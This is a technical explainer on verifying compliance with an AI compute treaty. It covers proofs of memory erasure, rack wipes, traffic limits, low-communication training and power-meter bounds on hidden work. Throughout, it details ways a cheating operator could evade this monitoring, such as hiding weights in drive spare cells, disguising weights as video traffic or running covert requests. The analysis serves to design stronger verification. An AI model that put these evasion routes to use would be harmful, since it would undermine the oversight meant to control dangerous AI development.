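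If an agreement had to start before all this was ready, MIRI would deal first with radio from ordinary components and signals in power lines, because an operator can use both without hiding any hardware. That order makes sense against a cheat with little time to prepare, but a state with years to prepare could choose whichever path the verifier had left until last.

Cankaya would set a much stricter limit for the sealed rooms used to replay replies, because the verifier's machines there handle the prover's secrets. These rooms are small enough to put inside shielded enclosures, which are expensive and would be impractical around every group of racks.

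## How can an untrusted machine prove that its memory was wiped?

The prover can keep a file of forbidden weights on a drive for months without sending a packet or a radio signal, so neither the taps nor the enclosures will reveal it. To remove such files, the verifier can require the prover to wipe the cluster's memory periodically. But the prover's own machines do the wiping, and the verifier does not trust them.

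### Why the usual methods don't convince a rival

Companies routinely wipe computers before they sell or scrap them. Deleting a file is the weakest method, because it usually removes only the file's entry in an index and leaves the contents in place until something overwrites them. Overwriting the whole drive is more thorough. Many drives also encrypt everything they store, so the owner can make the contents unreadable at once by destroying the key. NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand network switches, which contain drives, describes a command that erases the drive and destroys the key. The usual American guide to these methods, SP 800-88 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts them into clearing, purging and destroying, by how hard the data would be to recover.

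Apart from physical destruction, all of these methods rely on the machine to do what its owner tells it. That works when the owner wants the data gone, but under a treaty the owner may want to keep it. The owner could alter a drive to report a successful wipe without erasing anything, or copy the encryption key, which fits on a slip of paper, before destroying the original.

Trujillo-Rasua points out in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) that wiping a device when it changes hands protects the old owner's secrets and assures the new owner that nothing harmful remains. The verifier needs the same assurance as the new owner, even though it will never own the machine.

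An untrusted machine can use a proof of secure erasure to show that its memory was wiped. If a machine has room for two gigabytes and shows that it is holding two gigabytes of fresh random data, it cannot be holding anything else. The proof does not show that faint physical traces of the old data are gone, and *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) treats removing them as a separate problem. The verifier should therefore also make sure that nobody takes wiped drives to a laboratory, where the traces might be read.

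### Filling the memory with noise

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the first such proof, as a way to clean malware out of cheap wireless sensors. In the simplest version, the verifier sends as many random bits as the sensor's memory can hold, and the sensor sends them all back. Random data cannot be compressed, so malware that kept some space for itself could not store all the bits to send back.

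Sending everything twice is slow, so in a second version the sensor returns only a short code that it computes from all the data and a key. The key is the last piece of random data to arrive, so malware has to store everything else before it can compute the code. If the code were an ordinary hash, malware could process the data as they came in and never store them. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data took about a minute, and computing the code took another 28 seconds with the fastest of three methods.

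This argument assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has modified the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. The device also needs a little read-only memory to hold the wiping program. Perito and Tsudik note that no software check of this kind can work against modified hardware. That limit was reasonable when the opponent was malware, but under a treaty the opponent owns the hardware and may have had years to modify it. Every proof of this kind therefore depends on inspectors to find undeclared drives.

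Later researchers mostly tried to send less data. In *One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions*, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2011) designed functions that have a short description but take a lot of memory to compute. The verifier can then send a short random value, and the device has to fill its own memory to compute the answer. They proved this secure in the random oracle model, which assumes that the hash function behaves like a perfectly random one.

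The drawback is that the work grows with the square of the memory. For 130 gibibytes (GiB) in blocks of 32 bytes, that is about 2 × 10^19 steps, which would take roughly 15,000 years at 40.9 million hashes a second. In 2014 Karvelas and Kiayias reduced the work to slightly more than proportional to the memory, but their proof guaranteed the erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory.

All these methods assume that the device is cut off from outside help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) makes the weaker assumption that any helper is too far away to answer in time. The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks of the new data and times each reply. In 2019, Trujillo-Rasua had suggested timing the replies, but Bursuc and colleagues found that a cheating device could pass that test by computing some answers beforehand.

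| Method | Data the verifier sends | Memory the proof covers | Type of proof | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik, 2010 | As much as the memory holds | All | Informal | None allowed |
| Dziembowski and colleagues, 2011 | A short value | All | Formal | None allowed |
| Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014 | A short value | 1/32 | Formal | None allowed |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2024 | A short value (in two of three versions) | All but a small part | Formal, with a limit on the chance of cheating | Allowed if too slow to answer in time |

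### Labels that are slow to rebuild

If the machine generates the new data itself from a short seed, it can cheat by discarding some of the data and regenerating it when asked. The method has to make regeneration too slow for this to work.

Suppose the machine must fill its memory with a simple chain, in which each block is the hash of the one before. It could cheat by keeping only every thousandth block, which would free 99.9% of the memory. It could then rebuild any missing block with at most 999 hashes, which takes 24 microseconds at 40.9 million hashes a second.

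Bursuc and colleagues use a graph instead of a chain. A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, joined by one-way links that never form a loop. Each node gets a label, which the machine computes by hashing the node's number together with the labels of its parents, the nodes that link to it:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(p_k))

Nodes may have parents in distant parts of the graph, so a cheating machine gains little by keeping only a few well-chosen labels. But the first labels are still easy to rebuild, since they take only a hash or two from the seed. The machine therefore overwrites them after using them to compute later labels, so that only labels that are slow to rebuild stay in memory for the test.

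The graph has a property called depth-robustness. Suppose the machine should hold μ labels, but a cheating machine has stored only s labels from anywhere in the graph. Then at least μ − s of the labels the verifier might ask for lie at the end of a chain of at least γ missing labels. To produce one of these labels, the cheating machine has to compute at least γ hashes, one after another.

Let q be the number of hashes that a cheat can compute before the reply is due. The method is secure if

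q < γ

A cheat that has stored only 90% of the labels will then fail at least one question in ten on average. Its chance of passing r questions is at most 0.9^r, plus a negligible chance of lucky guesses. In an example from Bursuc and colleagues, malware that keeps 6 of a device's 100 kilobytes of memory has only a 0.1% chance of escaping detection after 112 questions.

By the same formula, small amounts of hidden data are harder to detect on an AI rack. According to Amodo, filling a large rack takes about 500 terabytes of data. The terabyte of forbidden weights would take up 0.2% of that, and about 2,300 questions would expose it with 99% probability. At a millisecond each, they would take 2.3 seconds. Exposing a hidden gigabyte would take 2.3 million questions, or nearly 40 minutes, and exposing a megabyte would take almost four weeks. The verifier can question many machines at once, but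 a short summary of forbidden research could still survive a wipe that would destroy the weights.

These figures apply to a cheat that may encode labels in any way but never guesses. The proof is weaker if the cheat may also guess. With 256-bit labels and 130 GiB of memory, the formula that Bursuc and colleagues give would rule out only cheats that keep nearly a fifth of the memory or more for themselves. They describe no attack that keeps this much, and they leave closing the gap to future work. Longer labels should help in the meantime, since 1,024-bit labels would bring the share below 5%.

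### A faster chip or a nearby helper

Amodo has built a version of this method for servers. The company measured 40.9 million hashes a second on an ordinary server processor, as samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports, and assumed that a reply takes at most a millisecond:

q = 40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900

The graph requires γ to be a power of two, so Amodo chose the next one up, 65,536. This makes the method secure against that processor by a factor of only 1.6. A cheat could not rebuild the chain faster by using more processors, because each hash needs the result of the one before. But a single chip that ran the chain 1.6 times as fast would void the guarantee, and a purpose-built circuit might well be that fast.

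A larger γ would widen the margin. By the formula that Bursuc and colleagues give for the size of the graph, making γ sixteen times larger raises the factor from 1.6 to about 26 and takes only 54% more hashing, though it also takes more working memory. The verifier could instead allow less time. Amodo considers a millisecond generous, because finding a block in RAM takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast network equipment adds only microseconds. With a limit of 100 microseconds, the factor would be 16 without any extra hashing. Finding a block on a drive takes longer, so drives may need a longer limit.

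The hash function may be a weaker point than the speed. Amodo uses BLAKE3 for the accelerators' memory and a function built from the AES cipher for RAM and drives. Each runs fast on one type of chip, so the accelerators cannot easily help a cheating prover rebuild the processor's labels, or vice versa. According to samdorey, the AES-based function is not a cryptographic hash but is close enough to a random oracle for this purpose. That claim needs an independent check, because the prover must know the AES key to compute the labels, and anyone with the key can run AES backwards, which is impossible with a random oracle.

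A nearby helper is harder to exclude by timing. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so a helper up to 100 kilometres away could in principle answer within Amodo's limit. Even a ten-microsecond limit would allow a helper up to one kilometre away, a range that covers most data centre sites. The verifier therefore also has to isolate the machine physically, by unplugging cables and using the enclosures. If only five kilobits per second can escape from a group of racks, a helper outside would need 51 milliseconds to send one 256-bit label, which is far too slow to meet the limit.

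A prover that can hide a fast chip in a server can probably hide a memory chip there too. It could then keep the forbidden file on the hidden chip and pass the test honestly, so undeclared storage seems a more serious threat than a thin margin.

### From a Raspberry Pi to a rack

Until recently, researchers had tried these proofs mainly on tiny devices. Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven methods on three microcontrollers, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. The proofs took several seconds on slow devices, and no method was best in every setting. Amodo's calculations use 130 GiB, about 300,000 times as much memory as the largest microcontroller had.

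Amodo started with a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a credit card. It wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the Pi's 2 gigabytes of RAM, along with an attached solid-state drive. Much of the difficulty came from the operating system, which normally decides where each program's data go. The system may move some of the data from RAM to a drive, so a program that appears to have filled the RAM may not have. Amodo therefore built the wiping program into the core of a stripped-down Linux system. If the program overwrote memory that the system needed, the machine crashed.

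The company then moved to a server with NVIDIA H200 accelerators. Filling 130 GiB requires about 4.4 billion labels. Building them as one graph requires 9.1 trillion hashes, or nearly 2,100 for each label kept in memory, which would take 61 hours at the measured speed.

Splitting the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller graph, makes this much faster. The formula for the graph's size gives only about 550 hashes per label for a chunk of 65,536 labels. That would cut the 61 hours to about 16, and most of the remaining gain presumably comes from working on many chunks at once. The verifier also saves time because it computes only the chunks it asks about. Each takes 36 million hashes, or less than a second.

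| Task | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fill 130 GiB as one graph | 61 hours | Calculated from the measured hash speed |
| Fill a GB200 tray, without drives | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on the H200 server |
| Fill one 1-terabyte drive | 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| Fill 15 terabytes of drives in a GB200 system | About 24 hours | Scaled up from the one drive |

Amodo has not reported wiping a GB200, the newer NVIDIA system in the table. It corrected its first results, which left out part of the rule that only slow-to-rebuild labels may count. The table gives the corrected figures.

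The drive in the test was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged 160 mebibytes a second overall. The 24-hour estimate assumes drives as slow as this one, filled one after another, so it may be too pessimistic. Filling eight such drives at the same time would take about three hours.

With faster drives, computing the labels might become the bottleneck. If 40.9 million hashes a second is the speed of one processor thread, as the other estimates suggest, 32 threads would need about 55 hours to compute the labels for 15 terabytes. Amodo proposes using the accelerators for this computation if necessary.

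### What stays unwiped

A machine cannot overwrite the program that is doing the wiping, or the drivers it needs to reach the accelerators. Amodo expects to get this unwiped memory below 1 GiB per machine with a minimal Linux system. But if each tray of four accelerators kept 1 GiB, a fleet of 200,000 accelerators would keep about 54 terabytes, enough for the prover to store more than fifty copies of the forbidden weights by splitting them across trays.

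Most of the remainder should hold known software, so the verifier can demand proof of its contents. Perito and Tsudik suggest including the working memory in the final code, since an honest machine's working memory depends only on what the verifier sent. This is harder on a server, where many things happen at once. A cheat might also compress the known software and use the freed space, which has defeated earlier checks of this kind.

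Other chips in the building also have memory. Firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device, is stored on separate chips, and a machine might not restart without it. Network switches have memory too, and some have drives. samdorey lists wiping the switches as future work.

Solid-state drives pose a problem because they contain more memory cells than their advertised capacity requires. The drive uses the spare cells to replace worn-out ones, and the computer cannot address the spares directly. The spare capacity is commonly at least 7%, which for 15 terabytes of drives is about one terabyte. A prover that controlled the drives' firmware could hide the entire forbidden model there and still answer every question about the advertised space. The verifier would have to count the cells when it inspects the drives and require firmware that lets the wipe reach all of them.

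### Everything at once

If the prover wipes its drives one at a time, it can move the forbidden file to the second drive while it wipes the first, then move it back before wiping the second. The same trick works between trays and between racks. All the memory that the file could reach therefore has to be full at the same time, and the verifier has to query unpredictable locations across all of it.

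Taken literally, this would mean shutting down the whole cluster for every wipe. The verifier could instead seal off one group of racks at a time, with its cables unplugged. In 43 minutes, a leak of five kilobits per second could carry only about 1.6 megabytes out of the group. That is too little to move the weights, but a small secret could leak to the next group and return later.

### Sending random data or cutting the power

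The verifier could also fill the memory by sending random data over a cable, as Perito and Tsudik first proposed. Amodo estimates that sending the 500 terabytes for a rack would take two to three hours at 400 gigabits per second. This method needs no graph, and a fast chip doesn't help a cheater, because nobody can recompute truly random data. If the machine returns a code computed from everything it received, the test covers every block instead of a sample, so it can detect even a small amount of leftover data. However, without timed questions, a helper that had copied the data could take as long as it needed to compute the code, so the rack must be completely isolated.

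The estimate covers only the network. To keep up with the network, the rack's drives would have to write a total of 50 gigabytes a second, which would take about 300 drives like the one Amodo tested. If the rack had no drives, there would be much less data to send, and the fast backend network could probably deliver it within minutes.

Cutting the power is simpler still, and it also clears small memories that a wiping program may miss. But RAM stores bits as electrical charge, which takes seconds to drain at room temperature and much longer when the chips are very cold. Because of this persistence, called data remanence, an attacker who restores the power quickly can read some of the old contents. The verifier would have to keep the power off long enough, monitor the temperature, and make sure that no hidden battery was powering a chip. It would also have to control what the machine loads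 when it restarts.

A power cut does not erase drives or firmware. One suggestion is to ban drives from the racks and keep them in separate storage units, from which the racks reload approved weights after each wipe. Amodo estimates that the wipe would then take 43 minutes per tray, or less with a power cut. The storage units' spare cells could still contain a hidden file, but the verifier would have far fewer places to inspect.

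## What does regular wiping add, and how often must it be done?

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends, relies partly on regular memory wipes. In 2026 a reader of the plan objected that if the verifier checks every bit a rack sends out, what the rack has in memory doesn't matter. A contributor to the plan replied that the other checks will probably leak a little, and that wipes limit what an operator can do with the leak.

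MIRI expects each group of eight racks to leak about five kilobits per second. At that rate, a fleet of 350 groups can send out the terabyte of forbidden weights in under eight weeks, if the operator can keep the file on the racks that long. If the verifier wipes the whole fleet once a day, each group can send out only 54 megabytes before the file is erased. The fleet can send out about 19 gigabytes in total, less than 2% of the file.

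Wiping also interferes with the training. An operator who trains at night has to keep the half-finished model somewhere during the day. If the verifier wipes the cluster every morning, the operator has to restart the training from scratch every evening, unless they can move the model off the cluster before the wipe and back on afterwards.

Regular wiping doesn't slow the leak. Each group still leaks about 20 gigabytes a year, which is easily enough to hold small secrets.

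### From one wipe to the next

Before wiping a rack, the operator moves its users to other racks and stops all work on it. The rack wipes its memory and proves that it was wiped. It then restarts, loads an approved program and approved weights, and resumes answering users.

If the operator could load any file, it could restore the forbidden weights after a wipe. The verifier's tap therefore hashes everything the rack loads and compares the hashes with those of the permitted files, so an approved file can't carry anything extra.

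These files need a faster connection than the one used for chat. Scher and Thiergart calculated that loading Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, at one megabit per second would take about 75 days. They suggest a physical switch that opens a fast link periodically, for example every 48 hours. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, would also exempt approved models from the limits on traffic. At 400 gigabits per second, a terabyte loads in 20 seconds.

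The list of hashes cannot keep out small programs. The rack still needs its ordinary connection for questions and commands, and the operator can send an unapproved program of a few megabytes that way. But the operator can't restore a large amount of data quickly. Old data can return only through the slow connection or by surviving in memory that the wipe missed, so t seconds after a wipe the rack holds at most

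old data = U + R × t

Here U is the amount of unwiped memory and R is the limit on incoming traffic. The rack can still produce new data of any size, but the next wipe will destroy it.

### A limit for each rack

Scher and Thiergart originally proposed using traffic limits alone, without any wipes, to prevent large training runs. When many racks train one model together, they constantly exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights, and a full set of gradients is as large as the model. Racks that only answer questions (inference) exchange text. For a group of 128 chips working on Llama 3.1 405B, they estimated that training needs 131 gigabytes per second in each direction and inference needs at most 85 kilobytes per second. They suggested a limit of 125 kilobytes per second.

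Clymer arrives at a similar limit, 100 kilobytes per second, from Google's traffic. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month with computing power equal to about 3 million H100s, which comes to some 20 kilobytes per second for a rack of 100. (Clymer also gives this as 12 billion tokens a second per rack, but the same inputs give about 6,000.)

A busier fleet would need more bandwidth. In Cankaya's examples, each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens a second, so a rack of 72 sends about 300 kilobytes per second if it sends only the tokens. If it wraps each token in 200 bytes of labels, it sends 29 megabytes per second. A machine outside the limited connection would therefore have to add the labels.

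One analysis of Plan A assumed a looser limit of 10 megabytes per second. At that rate, sending a one-terabyte model update takes about 28 hours. If the verifier wipes the rack every hour, at most 36 gigabytes, or 3.6% of the update, can get out between wipes.

Hourly wiping is not practical yet, because samdorey estimates that wiping a tray without drives takes 43 minutes, which is most of the hour. The table compares this with a five-minute wipe, which might be possible by cutting the power or sending random data over a fast network, though nobody has demonstrated it on a rack.

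| Time between wipes | Most that can pass at 10 MB/s | Most that can pass at 100 KB/s | Time lost to 43-minute wipes | Time lost to 5-minute wipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 864 GB | 8.6 GB | 3% | 0.3% |
| 6 hours | 216 GB | 2.2 GB | 12% | 1.4% |
| 1 hour | 36 GB | 360 MB | 72% | 8% |
| 10 minutes | 6 GB | 60 MB | Impossible | 50% |

Restarting the machines and reloading the weights would take additional time after every wipe.

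Lowering the limit by a factor of 100 has the same effect as wiping 100 times as often, and it causes no downtime. A verifier should therefore set the limit as low as the service can tolerate before asking for more frequent wipes. At 10 megabytes per second, a daily wipe achieves very little, because most of a terabyte of data can leave the cluster between wipes.

### Training that rarely communicates

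Limits on traffic are weakened by training methods that need much less communication. In DiLoCo, a method from Google, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the overall change. Scher and Thiergart report that in the first tests, on a model with only 150 million parameters, exchanging updates every 500 steps worked about as well as ordinary training. With 1.1 billion parameters, another team's version did slightly worse than ordinary training even when sites exchanged updates every 125 steps. Clymer cites later work from Google in which sites exchanged updates about 2,000 times less often with little loss.

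SparseLoCo also compresses the changes. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, used it to exchange updates every 30 steps, each 146 times smaller than the uncompressed 32-bit version. For a model with a trillion parameters, the same compression would reduce an update from four terabytes to about 27 gigabytes, which would take 46 minutes to send at 10 megabytes per second. If a step takes ten seconds, the racks would compute for five minutes and then wait 46 minutes for the update, so training would take about ten times as long.

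A tenfold slowdown is much less than would be desirable under Plan A, but the actual slowdown could be larger. Covenant-72B's developers combined only 20 copies of the model, while a large data centre would need thousands. They also did not train the same model in the ordinary way for comparison. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. That is weak evidence about what a state could do, since developers with the most chips also have fast networks and little reason to train this way.

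Wipes make the method much harder to use. A rack that has lost its copy must fetch the current model before it can rejoin the training. Each update is only 27 gigabytes, but 37 updates add up to a terabyte, the size of the whole model at one byte per weight. From then on, downloading the full model is at least as fast as fetching the updates, but it still takes 28 hours, so a rack that the verifier wipes every six hours will never catch up.

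It would also lose the optimiser state, a set of running averages that guides training. By one estimate, the weights and optimiser state of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, total 10 to 20 terabytes. Receiving even ten terabytes at this limit would take more than 11 days. An operator could probably restart the averages from zero, however, and accept slower progress.

Forbidden changes to an approved model are harder to prevent, because the approved weights are reloaded after every wipe and the operator has to restore only the changes. Developers can often store such changes compactly. If they take up ten gigabytes, or 1% of the model's size, the rack can receive them in 17 minutes at 10 megabytes per second, or in 28 hours at 100 kilobytes per second.

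### New weights from a secret site

The operator could also move the part of training that needs fast communication outside the monitored cluster. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favour the attempts that went well. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference and takes most of the computing. Clymer describes an operator that produces attempts on the 95% of its chips that the verifier watches, and adjusts the weights on the other 5%, which are in a secret data centre.

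This plan needs traffic in both directions. The best attempts have to get out, and Clymer assumes that 1% of a rack's output can pass replay undetected. That might be enough, because the model learns very little from most attempts. Replay that reproduces every bit would catch this output.

The new weights have to come in from outside, and checks on outgoing replies don't stop them. Clymer cites work that split a model into 32 independent parts, called experts. Each expert in a 100-gigabyte model would be about three gigabytes, which would take a little over eight hours to arrive at 100 kilobytes per second. Developers normally update the weights every few minutes during this kind of training, but Clymer thinks a delay of hours would do little harm.

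Clymer therefore recommends wipes every few minutes. On these numbers, a wipe every eight hours would come just before the upload finished, and a wipe every four hours would leave a good margin. Even a wipe every twelve hours would leave the operator less than four hours per cycle to use the expert. Wiping every few minutes would guard against much smaller experts, because only about six megabytes can arrive in one minute. Clymer knows of nobody who has split a 100-gigabyte model into 20,000 experts of that size without losing quality, but sees no strong argument that it can't be done.

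Wiping more often stops helping once the unwiped memory is larger than the amount of data that can arrive between wipes. A rack of 72 accelerators has 18 trays, so if each tray leaves one gibibyte unwiped, the rack leaves about 19 gigabytes. That would hold six of the three-gigabyte experts through any number of wipes, while the slow connection adds only 2.2 gigabytes in six hours. Until the prover can prove that the unwiped memory contains only known software, shrinking that memory would help more than wiping more often.

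Clymer calculates that one gigabyte of hidden data would take up only 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each. A wipe would have to cover more than 99.99% of the rack's memory to rule this out. Clymer therefore calls wipes "maybe impractical", and a later edit to the post lists replay and a check on memory use, but not wipes, as probably workable.

Small experiments may not need anything from before the wipe. Clymer suggests that a developer could train a model the size of GPT-3 on every rack every few hours and send out only the results. This seems much too fast, because training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which would take 100 H100s three months at 40% of their peak speed. In six hours, the same GPUs could train a model of two or three billion parameters, which is still useful for testing new methods.

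The limit on incoming traffic would be an obstacle here too. At 100 kilobytes per second, about a billion tokens of training text can arrive in six hours, and a model of that size would normally need around 50 billion. The operator could have the approved model write some of the text, so the limit might not prevent the training.

### Video and other large inputs

The gateway doesn't clean incoming traffic, so only the limit on how much can come in slows the return of hidden data. This limit can be very low for text, but it must be far higher for models that take a computer screen as input or control a robot. A hundred video feeds at five megabits per second each would bring in 62.5 megabytes per second, so an operator who disguised a terabyte of weights as video could restore it in about four and a half hours.

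Scher and Thiergart do not solve the problem of images and video. They suggest confining such work to certain groups of chips with extra oversight, or compressing the data on one side of the limited connection and expanding it on the other. They also consider limiting only a model's output and allowing any kind of input. This last option might be acceptable if the only aim were stopping racks from exchanging gradients, but it would largely defeat the purpose of the wipes.

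Separate racks for video seem the best of these options. The verifier could wipe them more often and keep the low limit everywhere else.

### Conversations that are still going on

Honest operators also want to keep some data through a wipe. Users return to old conversations, and a model working as an agent may spend days on one task. The rack caches the intermediate results for each conversation so the model doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text for each new token.

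Saving these caches and reloading them would give the operator an excellent place to hide data. At 30 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 10,000 tokens has a cache of about 300 megabytes, so the caches of about 3,300 such conversations could hide a terabyte of data. The text of each conversation takes up only 21 kilobytes, and the taps have already recorded it.

A sensible rule would be to save the text and rebuild the caches from it after each wipe. At the speed Scher and Thiergart give for reading text, a group of 128 chips could reread a thousand conversations of this length in about four minutes. Their figure assumes that speed grows in proportion to the number of chips. It dates from 2024, so a newer system may well be faster. With wipes every six hours, rereading would take about 1% of the chips' time.

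An agent's working files can go through the same process. They leave the rack as recorded output, which the verifier can check by replay, and the tap uses a hash to confirm that the same files return. Some files may be too large for the slow connection, and sending them over the fast one would require a complete check first.

### Storage outside the racks

Filling a system's drives could take about a day, so regular wipes are probably practical only if the racks have no drives and load approved weights from a separate store.

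The racks must not be able to write to that store. Otherwise a rack could save its hidden data there before a wipe and fetch it afterwards over the fast link. A one-way connection would stop racks from saving data there, and the hash check at the tap would detect any unapproved data coming back.

The fast link must also close as soon as the approved files have arrived. At 400 gigabits per second, ten extra seconds would let in 500 gigabytes, more than the slow connection would carry in 13 hours at 10 megabytes per second. If the hash doesn't match, the verifier could cut the power again and investigate the mismatch as a violation.

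The list of approved files needs just as much care, since anything on it can be reloaded at full speed after a wipe. A company that updates its model every week, or runs thousands of versions for different customers, will want to add files constantly. If the agreement lets the company add files without anyone tracing how they were made, it can put the forbidden model on the list.

### Wiping a few racks at a time

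Few operators would agree to stop an entire data centre four times a day. If they instead wipe the racks in turn, each for 43 minutes every six hours, about 12% of the racks are out of service at any moment and the chat service keeps running.

Hidden data can then escape the wipe by moving between racks, but the per-rack limit makes this tolerable. A wiped rack can receive only 10 megabytes per second, no matter how many other racks send it data, so recovering a terabyte takes 28 hours. Under the stricter limit of 100 kilobytes per second, it takes 116 days.

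For this to work, the limit has to apply to every connection between racks, including the backend network. Racks that keep a fast link between them have to be wiped together. The trays within a rack also have to be wiped together, because their internal links can move a terabyte in seconds. samdorey lists as future work partial and cumulative wipes, which would cover only some of a system's memory each time. With these, the same problem would arise inside a single machine, where no slow connection separates the wiped part from the rest.

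## Can undeclared work inside the cluster be limited as well as its results?

A wipe destroys any results of forbidden computing still stored on the racks, but the operator may already have got the results they wanted out of the cluster. MIRI expects each group of eight racks to leak five kilobits per second. That is far too slow for a file of weights, but it adds up to 54 megabytes a day, or about nine million words.

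Replaying the replies will not reveal the hidden work, because a replay does not show what else the chip was doing at the time.

### From a terabyte to a single bit

How much this matters depends on the size of the result the operator is after.

| Hidden result | Size | Time to leak at 5 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model | 1 terabyte | 50 years |
| A compact update to an approved model | 10 gigabytes | 6 months |
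| A research finding of 3,000 words | 17 kilobytes | 27 seconds |
| A yes or a no | 1 bit | Under a thousandth of a second |

The limit on leaks works well against the trained model. It is less reliable against the update, because a fleet of 350 groups leaking together could send out ten gigabytes in about 13 hours. It is useless against the last two. AI developers run many small experiments to decide how to build their next large model, and the useful result of an experiment may be one sentence, such as that a new method trains 20% faster. An operator could run such experiments on the fleet for months, and a technician could memorize the results and leave with them.

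The verifier can concentrate on outputs if the agreement is only meant to keep new models from being used. If the agreement is also meant to slow research, the verifier has to limit the computing itself.

Cankaya considers running an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, the hardest violation to detect. The program and the weights are both on the permitted list, and the results can be short. Cankaya therefore doubts that totals, such as the share of computing that goes into training, are enough, and wants records that identify every pass through a model.

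### Spare capacity in an honest service

Even an honest chat service leaves much of its chips' arithmetic unused. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for restricting a cluster's traffic, includes estimates for a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 accelerators. The rack serves a model with six trillion parameters, of which 400 billion work on each token. The speed at which the chips can read the weights from memory holds the rack to about 100,000 new tokens a second. That takes 8 × 10^16 operations a second, and the rack is capable of about 7 × 10^17, so nearly nine-tenths of its arithmetic is idle while it writes replies. (Reading users' questions keeps the chips much busier.)

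A separate hidden model would have to compete for the same busy memory. But extra requests to the approved model can share each read of the weights, so they add little time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* lists such unreported requests in a batch among the ways a cheat could exploit a check that accepts approximate matches.

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer suggests comparing the computing or memory that declared work requires with what the servers can provide. The verifier first replays a sample of replies to confirm that the declared model produced them, then measures how much computing or memory those replies required. Any capacity that the declared work does not account for could be used for hidden work.

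Clymer wants this method to account for more than 95% of the computing, because a state might keep about 5% of its chips at secret sites, and reducing the hidden share in declared clusters much further would gain little. Even so, 5% of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs is 10,000 GPUs, which could repeat the training of GPT-3 in about a day.

Memory may be easier to account for than arithmetic, since the verifier can have the prover fill any unused memory with random data and query it while the service runs. However, the amount of unused memory keeps changing. In Lucid Computing's example, the weights take up 6 of the rack's 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, and most of the rest is for the caches of current conversations. When few people are using the service, those caches would leave a terabyte free for undeclared work, unless the random data expanded as quickly as the caches shrank. This method would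 also do little to limit extra requests to the approved model, which need only small caches.

### What a power meter can exclude

Every operation costs energy, and a meter on the supply cable does not depend on any chip or software that the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter could miss. Their model of a chip's power draw is

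P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power used by everything else, such as idle circuits and cooling. The verifier sees only P. It could work out F if r were fixed and P₀ known, but the operator has a lot of control over both.

On an NVIDIA A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of this variation came from the number format, because arithmetic on 32-bit numbers uses far more energy than arithmetic on 8-bit ones. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a further factor of nearly two, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors.

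The calculation assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran, which the verifier has to establish by replay or some other means. The verifier must accept any energy reading up to the maximum that honest work could have produced. If the operator uses less energy than that on the declared work, it can use the difference for hidden work. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

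Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. When the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit ones, the measurements give two limits on the hidden work, again as a share of capacity:

- energy: 2.14h + 0.26
- time: 2(1 − h)

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about P₀, and the 2 from the A100 doing 8-bit operations twice as fast. The lower of the two limits applies. The worst case for the verifier is at h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16. At that point, the meter could miss more hidden operations than the chip could have done if it had spent the whole period on declared work.

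The 116% figure is an upper limit that perhaps no real schedule reaches, so Kimpson and colleagues also tried the attack. They ran pairs of jobs that drew the same total energy, one with only declared work and one with hidden work added. The hidden work used up to 41% of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this chip is probably between 41% and 116%.

The verifier can do better with more information. In the table, each row assumes everything in the rows above it.

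| What the verifier also knows | Hidden work the meter cannot exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy the declared work takes, from rerunning it under the same conditions | 34% |
| That hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two language-model layers they tested | 7.1% |
| That the chip was in use throughout, and so never cold | 5.9% |

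The last figure is close to Clymer's 5%, but it holds only under demanding conditions. Rerunning the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage and therefore the energy per operation. An aerial beside the rack might be able to pick up the clock's frequency, but no method of observing the clock is ready for use, and without one the limit stays near 100%. The 34% figure also depends on the verifier's and prover's chips differing in energy use by only a few per cent, which is true of A100s of the same model but may not hold across different hardware.

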